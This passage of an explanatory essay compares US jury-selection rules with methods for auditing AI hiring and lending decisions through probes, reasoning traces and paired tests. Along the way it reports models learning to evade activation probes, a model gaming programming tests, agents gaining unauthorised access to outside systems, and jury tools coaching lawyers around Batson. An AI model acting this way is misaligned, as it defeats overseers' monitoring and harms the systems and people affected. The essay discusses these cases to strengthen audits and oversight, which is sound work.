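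The probes sometimes did much worse on unfamiliar material. For one of the tested models that reason in internal numbers instead of words, the probe's score on common-sense questions fell from 0.78 to 0.53, barely better than guessing, when the questions came from a new source. An auditor who tested the probe only on familiar questions would have trusted it too much.

### Can we trust the reading?

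The justices could read "definite NO's" for themselves, although they had to consider who wrote it and why. Activations contain no words, so researchers have to interpret them. They call a direction in the activations "race" because it separates two groups of files, but it may also capture other differences between those groups. Some researchers train a second network to translate activations into text, but that translation can fail. On the common-sense questions, a decoder that Ferreira and colleagues tested produced the same uninformative phrase, beginning with "People", for every internal step.

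In *Foster*, the Court gave weight to a page by an unknown author because it agreed with other evidence. Probes need similar support, much of it from paired tests. Ferreira and colleagues used paired runs to label the examples that trained their probes, and Karvonen and Marks used paired résumés to check that their intervention worked. Reading a model's internals therefore adds to an outcome audit but does not replace it.

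A probe can, however, rate a single decision, which a pattern of strikes cannot do. This might help an applicant who wants to know why a model refused their loan. But a probe with a score of 0.81 would rank a pair of cases in the wrong order about one time in five, so its rating of one refusal would be weak evidence by itself.

Finding a bias before it affects decisions is harder still. Karvonen and Marks looked for early signs of race and gender in the internals of models that appeared fair in simple tests. Stronger signs seemed to go with larger biases in realistic tests, but the researchers had too few models to be confident. Their attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

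Training can also make a probe less reliable. Ferreira and colleagues cite research in which models evaded probes that read their activations, and they leave open which probes would still work after reinforcement learning. If a developer rewards a model whenever a probe detects no bias, the model may learn to represent the same bias in a form the probe doesn't detect. Similarly, a prosecutor's office could stop writing notes but keep striking black jurors. A developer could reduce this risk by using some probes only for auditing, never for training.

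## What changed where courts stopped looking for the lawyer's true reason?

Private notes, strike counts and comparisons between jurors help a judge work out why a lawyer struck a juror. Since 2018, several states have let judges void a strike without determining the lawyer's true reason, and Arizona has abolished peremptory strikes.

Washington State acted first, after an appeal over the murder trial of Kirk Saintcalle, who is black. Prosecutors had struck Anna Tolson, the only black person in the jury pool. *The End of Batson* (Frampton and Osowski, 2024) recounts that they questioned her far more than anyone else, largely about racial prejudice in the legal system. They justified the strike by saying that she had been inattentive and that a friend of hers had recently been killed. The Washington Supreme Court upheld the strike in *State of Washington v. Kirk Ricardo Saintcalle* (2013),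 because *Batson* requires purposeful discrimination and the trial judge had found none. But the court said that *Batson*'s procedures were not robust enough, and suggested changing the court rules.

### Washington's General Rule 37

The court adopted its new rule in April 2018. Under Washington Courts' *GR 37 Jury Selection*, a lawyer objects simply by citing the rule, and the other side must give its reasons. The judge must then refuse the strike if "an objective observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor". Under this *objective-observer standard*, the judge does not have to find purposeful discrimination. The imagined observer knows that unconscious and institutional biases, as well as deliberate discrimination, have unfairly excluded jurors in Washington.

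Judges still look at much of the evidence they used under *Batson*, including unequal questioning, similar jurors whom the lawyer kept, and the lawyer's strikes in this and earlier cases. They also consider whether the stated reason is disproportionately associated with a race. The rule presumes seven reasons to be invalid:

- previous contact with the police
- distrust of the police, or a belief that they engage in racial profiling
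- a close relationship with someone the police have stopped or arrested, or a court has convicted
- living in a high-crime neighbourhood
- having a child outside marriage
- receiving state benefits
- not being a native English speaker

A lawyer who wants to rely on a juror's demeanour must alert the court so that others can check it. If neither the judge nor the opposing lawyer confirms the behaviour, the reason is invalid.

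The word "could" was controversial. In *State of Washington v. Amanuel Tesfasilasye*, Chief Justice González (2022) explained that "would" might have forced judges to endorse an accusation of deceit or racism before voiding a strike, and judges had been reluctant to endorse such accusations under *Batson*.

In that case, a jury had convicted Tesfasilasye, a black Eritrean immigrant, of rape. The prosecutor had struck a Korean-born nurse whose son had pleaded guilty to a sexual offence that he denied committing. The prosecutor said the experience raised concerns about her view of the justice system. The trial judge allowed the strike while admitting that she had said nothing against the system and that it was "more of a gut" feeling.

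The Washington Supreme Court disagreed. A close relationship with a convicted person is on the list, and González wrote that the State had "simply used different language" to describe it. The prosecutor had also kept two jurors who were less sure they could be unbiased. The trial judge had allowed another strike, against a Latino man, after asking what an observer "would think" instead of what an observer could think. The court voided both strikes and ordered a new trial, without finding that the prosecutor had meant to discriminate.

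### California and the states that followed

California's legislature passed a similar law in 2020. It has applied to criminal trials since January 2022 and was scheduled to extend to civil trials in 2026. *Section 231.7* of the California Code of Civil Procedure (2024) also covers sex, sexual orientation, religion and other traits. A judge must void a strike if there is a "substantial likelihood" that an objectively reasonable person would view one of these traits as a factor. The law defines a substantial likelihood as more than a mere possibility but below the "more likely than not" standard.

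California presumes thirteen reasons for striking a juror to be invalid, including the juror's clothing, neighbourhood and unemployment. To rely on one of them, a lawyer must show by clear and convincing evidence that a reasonable person would view the reason as unrelated to the juror's group and that it bears on the juror's ability to be fair. In *California v. Jaime*, according to Justia's summary, the prosecutor offered no such evidence for striking a woman whose cousin had a murder conviction.

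The thirteenth presumption turns comparative juror analysis into a rule. It covers any reason for striking a juror that applies similarly to someone outside that juror's group whom the lawyer questioned and kept. The two jurors "need not share any other characteristics", so California has rejected Justice Thomas's view that they must match on every reason the lawyer gave.

The California Supreme Court first interpreted the law in *People v. SanMiguel*, in July 2026. According to California Courts Newsroom's *Confirmed Inattentiveness Insufficient to Support Peremptory* (2026), a lawyer who strikes a juror for inattention must explain why the inattention matters in that case, even if the judge also saw it. But At the Lectern's *Supreme Court interprets Justice Liu-influenced statute to prevent discriminatory jury selection* (2026) notes that failing to give this explanation does not automatically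 void the strike. The judge must still weigh any other reasons and the circumstances.

In 2022, Connecticut and New Jersey adopted rules modelled on Washington's. By Frampton and Osowski's count, about 18 percent of Americans then lived in the five states that had replaced *Batson*'s test or abolished peremptory strikes.

Colorado's rule, in force since 2 January 2026, is much weaker. *Colorado Supreme Court adopts scaled-back racial bias rule after 2.5 years* (Colorado Politics, 2025) reports that the court dropped an advisory committee's proposed list of presumptively invalid reasons, which prosecutors had uniformly opposed. Judges may consider unconscious bias but should not speculate about motives, and the court said the rule does not alter *Batson*.

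### Arizona abolishes the strike

In 2021, Arizona's Supreme Court considered two proposals. One resembled Washington's rule, and the other, from appeal judges Peter Swann and Paul McMurdie, would abolish peremptory strikes. A committee representing the state's trial courts reported on Arizona Courts' rules forum (2021) that it had voted eleven to four for abolition, with three abstentions. The court, though very conservative, chose abolition, the more radical proposal. Frampton and Osowski interviewed people involved, including the chief justice, to find out why, and many of them had considered the Washington approach "too woke".

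Arizona abolished peremptory strikes in January 2022, and a lawyer who wants to remove a juror has since had to show that the juror probably cannot be fair. The state supreme court also encouraged written questionnaires and longer questioning, and advised judges not to coax jurors into promising to set their opinions aside. Arizona State Law Journal's *Arizona Eliminates Peremptory Challenges* (2022) reports that a Republican bill to restore the strikes in criminal trials passed a House committee six to four. Abolition was still in force when *Arizona's Elimination of Peremptory Challenges* (McMurdie, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reviewed its effects.

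### One juror under five rules

In an invented case, a black woman tells the court that she distrusts the police because officers have treated her badly, but that she could judge the case fairly. The prosecutor strikes her for that distrust. The prosecutor also struck white jurors who said the same thing, questioned everyone equally, and has no record of striking black jurors more often.

| Rule | What the judge has to decide | Probable result |
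|---|---|---|
| *Batson* | Did the prosecutor strike her because of race? | The strike stands |
| Washington | Could an observer view race as a factor, given that the reason is presumptively invalid? | The strike fails unless the prosecutor overcomes the presumption |
| California | Is there clear and convincing evidence that the reason is unrelated to race and affects her fairness? | The strike probably fails |
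| Colorado | Did the prosecutor discriminate, perhaps through unconscious bias? | The strike probably stands |
| Arizona | Has the prosecutor shown that she probably cannot be fair? | She probably serves |

If a lawyer's real reason for striking a juror is the juror's distrust of the police, the judge has no pretext to find under *Batson*. In a similar case in 2021, Utah's Supreme Court upheld a strike against the only person of colour in a jury pool. Frampton and Osowski report that the court acknowledged *Batson* does not limit strikes over bad experiences with the police, although such strikes may disproportionately remove people of colour.

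In Washington, the prosecutor's sincerity would not be enough. Treating white jurors the same way would help, but the observer knows that this reason has often kept people of colour off juries. The rule does not specify how a lawyer can overcome the presumption, so the result is uncertain.

### More reversals, but different juries?

Appeal courts in Washington have become much readier to overturn a trial judge's decision to allow a strike. McMurdie and colleagues cite a 2023 count by Finley Riordon, which found one such reversal between 1995 and 2017 and at least eight after the new rule. But the new standard is easier to meet, so reversals would rise even if lawyers had not changed their behaviour. If trial judges apply the rule well, reversals could later fall while more jurors of colour serve.

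There is little evidence about how often lawyers object. In *Using a Court Rule to Address Implicit Bias in Jury Selection*, McMurdie and colleagues report early anecdotes from Sloan (2020), which don't establish rates. Some lawyers had become more hesitant to strike, and others had seen several objections within six months. Judges and lawyers had also used the rule against the defence.

No sound study appears to have measured whether the rules in Washington or California changed who serves on juries. One obstacle is that only 19 states collect data on prospective jurors' race and ethnicity, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *States' Failure to Collect Juror Race Information Contributes to "Whitewashed" Jury Box* (2024).

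Arizona has better data, at least for Maricopa County, where most of the state's residents live. McMurdie and colleagues compared 2019 with 2022, though some of their 2019 figures also include 2018, and their 2022 conviction figures run into April 2023.

| Maricopa County | Before abolition | After abolition |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal juries that could not agree | 27 of 409 | 13 of 195 |
| Charges on which the jury convicted | 81.9% | 79.0% |
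| Average time to select a jury | 0.72 days | 0.78 days |
| Average length of a criminal trial | 7.0 days | 7.2 days |
| Prospective jurors needed per juror seated | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The effect on the makeup of juries was small. In 2019, people who did not identify as white made up 23.4 percent of criminal jury pools but only 20 percent of jurors, a gap of 3.4 percentage points. By 2022 the gap had shrunk by about a third, and the share of jurors of colour had risen by 6 percent. If that is 6 percent of the original 20, there was about one more juror of colour per hundred jurors.

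The share of jurors of colour in civil trials rose by 15 percent, from 18.4 to about 21 percent on the same reading, but the loss during selection shrank by only about a sixth, or 0.4 points. Most of the increase must therefore have come from a change in the jury pool, which the end of peremptory strikes does not explain. The Hispanic share rose by 15 percent in criminal trials and fell by 4 percent in civil ones.

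The effect may have been small in part because the two sides' strikes had partly cancelled out, as in Mississippi. In 2019, prosecutors in Maricopa County struck black people at a rate 40 percent above their share of the pool, while defence lawyers struck them at a rate 57 percent below it. Abolition could therefore have prevented many discriminatory strikes without much changing the makeup of juries.

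The comparison covers one county and has no control group. Criminal jury trials fell by more than half between the two years, so the cases may have differed. The pandemic, the new questionnaires and higher pay for jurors may also have affected the results. McMurdie had proposed the reform himself, though he and his colleagues acknowledge most of these limits.

### Objections to the reforms

Trial lawyers value peremptory strikes because a biased juror can promise to be fair. Fradella, Spohn and colleagues (2025) surveyed 195 people in the legal system for *Justice system actors' perceptions of the elimination of peremptory challenges in Arizona*. Judges tended to support abolition because they thought it made jury selection more efficient, while trial lawyers regretted losing control and worried about fairness.

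McMurdie and colleagues answer that the share of juries unable to agree stayed at just under 7 percent. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the juries that agreed were biased. Convictions fell slightly, which gives no support to fears that abolition would hurt defendants. *Evaluating the Elimination of Peremptory Challenges in Arizona*, which draws on interviews with public defenders, calls the reform workable and notes that the changes to questioning were designed to partly replace peremptory strikes.

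The rules in Washington and California will void some honest strikes. Blaine Gibson, a judge who co-chaired Washington's working group, objected that asking whether someone "could" see race as a factor was like asking whether it was possible, and "anything is possible". In the Washington Supreme Court's *State v. Bell* (2025), the struck juror had said during questioning, "I wasn't paying attention. I lost track." That sounds like a sincere reason to prefer someone else, but according to CaseMine's *State v. Bell*, the court ruled that a single momentary lapse did not justify the strike.

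Defenders of the rules can reply that the rules don't require anyone to call the lawyer a racist, and that a juror who cannot be fair can still be removed for cause. Wrongly voiding a strike usually just seats a qualified juror. The consequences are much more serious when an appeals court decides that a judge should have voided a strike. Daily Journal's *Court finds trial judge erred in allowing peremptory challenge* (2026) reports that a California court overturned a 26-year sentence in a rape case for this reason.

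California requires a new trial when a judge wrongly allows a strike, whether or not the mistake affected the verdict. At the Lectern describes a 2026 dissent arguing that this rule violates the state constitution, a question *SanMiguel* left open. But in *People v. Guzman* (2025), the California Court of Appeal held that wrongly voiding a strike does not lead to automatic reversal. Judges who are unsure therefore have a reason to void the strike.

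Prosecutors object most to the presumption against strikes based on distrust of the police, since a juror who disbelieves officers may reject good evidence. *AB3039*, a 2023–24 California bill, proposed removing views about law enforcement from the list of presumptively invalid reasons. *Tesfasilasye* answers the objection on the grounds that police arrest and search people of colour more often, and that the listed reasons do not accurately show who is fit to serve.

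Lawyers may also learn from the lists to reword their reasons. In *People v. Uriostegui*, the California Court of Appeal considered a strike for "lack of life experience". It held that lawyers may not use such a phrase to cover a listed reason, such as unemployment, unless they explain how that reason affects the juror's fairness and the judge makes express findings. González's court also recognized rewording. These cases show that judges can identify the reason behind a phrase, but not how often rewording succeeds.

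Abolition avoids that problem but makes removals for cause more important. Judge Jacobs of Arizona's Court of Appeals noted in one appeal that lawyers must now rely on these removals alone, and the parties were arguing over what standard applied. Removals for cause can exclude many people of colour, as they did in *Pitchford*. Offit watched federal prosecutors seek them because of jurors' financial hardship or bad experiences with the police, and never heard a prosecutor express concern about the racial effect. Arizona's reform does not solve this, though longer questioning may give judges better grounds for their decisions.

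### Strikes recommended by AI

Lawyers can now buy AI tools that score prospective jurors and recommend whom to strike. Serra (2026) warns in *Stacking the Deck* that these tools use details such as postcodes and surnames, which can stand in for race or ethnicity. Suppose a program gives a juror a low score partly because of where she lives, and a lawyer who doesn't know how the program works strikes her because of the score. The lawyer can truthfully tell the judge that the score was the reason. Under *Batson*, the judge would have difficulty finding a discriminatory purpose.

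An expert with access to the program could test for algorithmic bias by running paired tests that change only the juror's surname or address, so Serra goes too far in writing that no court can detect such bias without discernible intent. But *Batson* would still require a discriminatory purpose, which is the harder problem.

An objective standard avoids this problem. A judge in Washington could ask whether an observer could view race as a factor in the score, and consider the lawyer's overall pattern of strikes. In California, a juror's neighbourhood is a presumptively invalid reason for a strike, whether a person or a program relied on it. These examples apply the rules' wording to a new situation and do not describe any court's ruling.

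The lawyer might also hide the program's role and give another reason. Serra reports that some tools, when tested, coached users to get around *Batson*. She proposes judging strikes by objective patterns, making it easier to remove jurors for cause, and requiring audits of the tools.

### A list of suspect reasons for traces

A bank could use a similar list to review its lending model's reasoning traces, though this is an inference from rules for lawyers and would need testing. The list might include an applicant's neighbourhood or style of writing. If one of these appeared in a trace as a reason for refusing a loan, a reviewer would hold the refusal until someone showed that the reason was relevant to repayment. The reviewer could also reject a vague reason, such as "inconsistent information", unless something in the file confirmed it. The reviewer could make both checks without deciding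 whether the trace was faithful.

But a list can flag only the reasons that appear in a trace. In the invented loan case, the stated reason was the applicant's debts, which no bank would treat as suspect. California's thirteenth presumption would work better in that case, because the same debts had not prevented approval in the paired test. And if a developer trained the model to avoid the listed reasons, the model might learn to write something like "lack of life experience" instead.

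## Do outcome audits work better than reading explanations for AI systems?

Outcome audits work better than reading traces for decisions that a model makes many times and an auditor can rerun, such as hiring and lending. For rare misconduct, reading traces works better because there is no pattern to measure and the auditor may not know what to test.

| | Outcome audit | Explanation audit |
|---|---|---|
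| What the auditor needs | Many decisions, or permission to rerun the model | Traces that people or software can read |
| What it can reveal | A factor that shifts decisions, even if no trace cites it | A reason or plan that nobody thought to test for |
| What it can miss | Rare events and untested factors | Influences that the traces omit |
| Earliest warning | During testing, or after enough real decisions | Sometimes before the model acts |

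### Hiring and lending

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of invented applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs. The applicants in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively black name and the other a distinctively white one. The models could answer only yes or no, so there was no trace to read.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points across 24,024 pairs. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white applicants, and nine favoured black applicants by 0.4 to 3.0 points.

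Karvonen and Marks found that traces, where they exist, often omit such influences, and so did Arcuschin and colleagues. Training a model to reason may not change this. On loan decisions, Arcuschin and colleagues found as many undisclosed influences in QwQ-32B as in a related model without that training.

An outcome audit applies only to the model and conditions it tested. Among OpenAI's models, a gap in favour of white applicants in 2023 was followed by a 0.61-point gap in favour of black applicants in GPT-4o mini and no significant gap in GPT-5.4 mini. An employer relying on an old audit could have been wrong even about which group its model favoured. Gao and colleagues also switched off reasoning in the GPT-5 models, so an employer that leaves it on might get different results.

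### Misconduct that happens rarely

If a model misbehaves in one run out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one case. An auditor would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 percent chance, and would still have to recognise the misconduct.

Reading a trace can reveal misconduct in a single run. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without doing the work. A second model caught 95 percent of the cheating when it could read the traces as well as the actions, but 60 percent when it saw only the actions.

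Training may help explain this difference. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that developers usually reward a model for its final answer and do not grade the trace directly. A model can therefore learn to keep signs of misconduct out of its answers while leaving them in its traces. Reading traces can also identify harmful intent or flawed reasoning before the model acts, according to the *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

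In 2026, OpenAI's internal agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at OpenAI itself. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its trace monitoring would probably have caught this activity. The monitoring was not running at the time, so the statement is OpenAI's judgment rather than a measured detection rate.

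Davies and Bearman want developers to publish the *uplift* from traces, meaning how much better a monitor performs when it can read them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already publish some version of this, but they use different tasks and measures. Uplift alone can also mislead, because it is zero whenever traces make no difference, whether monitors catch 60 percent of misconduct or 95 percent. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend also publishing the share of harmful behaviour that escapes detection.

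Traces may become less useful for this purpose as newer models depend on them less. It is also unclear how often traces omit what matters in dangerous cases, because Bürger and colleagues measured omissions only in harmless tasks.

### The four-fifths rule

Audits of hiring often use a simpler measure than a paired test. Under the *four-fifths rule*, from US federal guidelines issued in 1978, an auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. A result below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If a tool selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio is 30 / 40, or 0.75, so the tool fails.

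With rates of 40 and 50 percent, the gap is still 10 points, but the ratio is 0.8, so the tool passes. The rule is therefore poor at detecting the effects that paired tests find. The largest undisclosed influence that Arcuschin and colleagues found was 6 points, which gives a ratio below 0.8 only if the favoured group's rate is under 30 percent. At higher rates, a tool with any of the undisclosed influences they found would pass.

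A ratio can also hide biases that offset each other, as in this invented example.

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 200 of 500 (40%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 0.5 |
| Nurse | 100 of 500 (20%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 0.5 |
| Both jobs together | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 1.0 |

Differences in real decisions can also partly cancel out. In the study by Gao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 of the pairs, about 15 percent. The overall gap was only 3 points in favour of black applicants, which implies that about 2,180 of those pairs favoured the black applicant and about 1,460 the white one. Some of these differences may reflect general sensitivity to wording, but the overall gap does not show how often changing the name changed the answer.

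The rule can also flag a legitimate difference. Suppose a hospital needs licensed nurses, and 60 percent of applicants from one group and 40 percent from another have a licence. If the tool selects half of the licensed applicants in each group and nobody else, the selection rates are 30 and 20 percent, a ratio of 0.67, even though the tool treats licensed applicants from both groups alike.

A paired test would correctly find no effect of group membership in the hospital's tool. But it would also find none in a tool that didn't use race but rejected people for living in mostly black postcodes. The ratio might reveal that problem, so an auditor has reason to use both.

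### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year. They must publish a summary that includes selection rates and ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio. It also covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, so an employer can decide that the law does not apply because its recruiters make the real decisions.

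For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found only 18 published audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to candidates. Outsiders could not tell whether the other employers were breaking the law, had no such tool, or had decided that their tool was exempt. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who work in algorithmic auditing and concluded that vague definitions had left auditors, software vendors and employers to decide what the law meant in practice.

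The city's enforcement did not make up for this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency responsible for the law. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

An employer whose tool has a poor ratio has a reason to read the law narrowly, because publishing the ratio could lead to a lawsuit. These studies do not show how many employers did this, but they show that regulators can end up with very little data when employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

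### Disparate-impact law in late 2026

A *disparate impact* claim, unlike a *Batson* challenge, does not require the judge to find a discriminatory purpose. Bains explains in *When Machines Discriminate* that a seemingly neutral system is unlawful under this doctrine if it disadvantages a protected group in practice. The system's owner can defend it by showing that it serves a substantial and important interest and that no less discriminatory design is available.

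Kim and Eisler argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026) that this law works better for decisions made by algorithms than for those made by people. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a class action covering about 1.5 million claims, partly because thousands of managers used their own discretion and the plaintiffs could not identify a common practice. A program that screens every applicant is a single practice, and experts can rerun it and test alternatives.

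Explanations still matter under this doctrine, because an employer has to show that a practice with unequal results is related to the job and necessary for the business. Kim and Eisler point out that this will be difficult for a company that cannot explain what its model is doing.

A language model's bias can depend on its prompt, as it did in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, so the claim that an algorithm is always consistent is too strong.

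Disparate impact is still part of federal employment law, but the Trump administration has abandoned it. Bains recounts that an April 2025 executive order called for ending its use wherever possible. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations, and another order told federal agencies to argue that existing federal law overrides state AI laws. On 9 June 2026, the department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion against the doctrine on constitutional grounds. Kim and Eisler note that a later administration can reverse that opinion.

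Private plaintiffs can still sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none. One rejection came in less than an hour. In May 2025, a federal court described the software's recommendation system as a "unified policy" and allowed a nationwide group claim to go forward. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a judge ruled that Workday must face class claims on behalf of black applicants, women and older workers. These rulings do not establish that the software discriminated.

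Such claims are hard to bring without data. Rejected applicants see only their own results, and many do not know that a program screened them. To put existing law to use, Kim and Eisler propose letting testers submit invented applications, requiring companies to report results by group, and giving regulators a right to audit. But a regulator that has renounced disparate impact is unlikely to use that right, so for now the data would mainly help states and private plaintiffs.

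### The case for reading explanations

Reasoning traces can help an auditor decide which factors to vary. Grok 4.1 Fast's trace for an applicant called Shanice included the remark that she was probably from an underrepresented minority. One race-related factor appeared in 67.5 percent of Grok's ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent of GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1 still favoured black-sounding names in hiring by about 3 points. Reading Grok's traces would have given an auditor good reason to test names in both models.

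Explanations also help people contest decisions. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. If a bank tells a woman it refused her loan because of a debt she has already repaid, she can correct the record. An audit of 2,000 other applications will not find that mistake. However, a reason that had no effect on the decision can mislead her. The bank can check whether the debt affected the decision by correcting the figure and running her application again.

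A trace may also reveal whether a model did something deliberately. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), which begins with the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, argues that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability. If logs show that an agent sent commands to an outside server, its trace may show whether it planned to get around a restriction or mistook the server for part of its test. These are different problems for investigators. If staff had read similar plans earlier and done nothing, the traces could also help establish what the developer knew.

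The law does not always need this evidence. *The Phantom Agent*, a law article, argues that courts often infer legal intent from conduct or assign it to a responsible party, and that intent has never been simply a report on someone's state of mind. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) goes further. It compares a language model that produces a defamatory falsehood to a defective product and proposes that the people who design and use such models bear the costs of the harm.

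This makes traces less important for deciding who should pay. They still help prevent a repeat, because a developer who knows only that an agent attacked a server may not know what to fix.

### A combined audit of a lending model

The following proposed audit combines methods that researchers have tested separately, and all the numbers are invented. A bank wants to know whether it can use a language model to decide on loans.

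The auditor reads 200 traces, half of them from refusals, to find candidate factors. Debts appear in many of the traces, and a gap in employment appears in some. The auditor then adds details that appear in the files but not in the traces, such as postcodes and first names, which brings the list to 12 factors.

In paired tests, the auditor makes two versions of each of 2,000 applications that differ in one factor, and runs them separately. The auditor repeats this for each factor and runs matched paraphrases as a control. With 12 factors, the threshold for McNemar's test is about 8.2. The table shows three of the results.

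| Change to the application | Approved only without the change | Approved only with the change | Test statistic | Rise in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer postcode | 170 | 90 | 24.6 | 4 points |
| Gap in employment | 240 | 60 | 108 | 9 points |
| Black-sounding first name | 100 | 96 | 0.1 | 0.2 points |

The model refuses 920 of the 2,000 applications when they have poorer postcodes and 840 when they have wealthier ones. At least 80 of the 920 refusals, or 8.7 percent, therefore depend on the postcode. The postcode appears as a reason in only 9 of the 920 traces, or 1 percent. Bürger and colleagues' measure divides the rate of disclosure by the rate of influence. The result is 0.01 / 0.087, or about 0.11, so the traces greatly understate the postcode's influence.

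The model refuses 980 applications with an employment gap and 800 without one. At least 180 of the 980 refusals, or 18 percent, depended on the gap, and 30 percent of the traces cite it. By this measure, the traces disclose the gap well enough.

**Examining internals where the two disagree.** The auditor now investigates the postcode, which the model may use as a clue to race or to wealth. If the bank has access to the model's internals, the auditor can use a separate set of files to find a direction in the activations for each, then move the activations to the midpoint along that direction and repeat the test. Karvonen and Marks preferred the midpoint partly because setting such directions to zero stopped some models from giving valid answers.

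Neutralising the race direction leaves the gap at 3.8 points, while neutralising the wealth direction reduces it to 0.7. The model therefore seems to use the postcode mainly as a proxy for wealth. If the bank could use the model only through a commercial service, the auditor could instead compare postcodes with similar incomes but different racial makeup.

**Decide what would block deployment.** The bank should set these rules before it sees any results:

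- The bank does not deploy the model if changing a protected trait, such as race, shifts approvals by 1 point or more, or if the test is too small to rule that out. Disclosing the trait in the trace makes no difference.
- An undisclosed factor blocks deployment unless the bank can show that it helps to predict repayment. If it does help, the bank can use the model but must not give applicants its traces as the reasons for a refusal.
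- A disclosed factor that predicts repayment is acceptable, provided the bank also checks approval rates by group and looks for a less discriminatory alternative.

The limit of 1 point is a judgment. For a bank with 100,000 applications a year, it represents 1,000 decisions.

Under these rules, the bank can't deploy the model if its records show that postcode adds nothing to the prediction beyond the applicant's own income and debts. The employment gap may be acceptable if it predicts repayment. But if many of the gaps come from parental leave, the model could still refuse more women, so the bank should test a version that ignores such leave.

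The result for first names does not show that the model is unbiased either. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.2 points in favour of black-sounding names to 1.6 points against them, so the test does not rule out a shift of 1 point. With 8,000 pairs and the same rate of flips, the margin of error would shrink from 1.4 points to about 0.7.

The bank could remove postcodes from the files, but it would have to repeat the audit because the model might get the same information from an employer's address. It should also repeat the audit whenever the model or its instructions change. After deployment, staff or software should keep reading traces for problems that the paired tests did not cover, such as the model making up an applicant's income.
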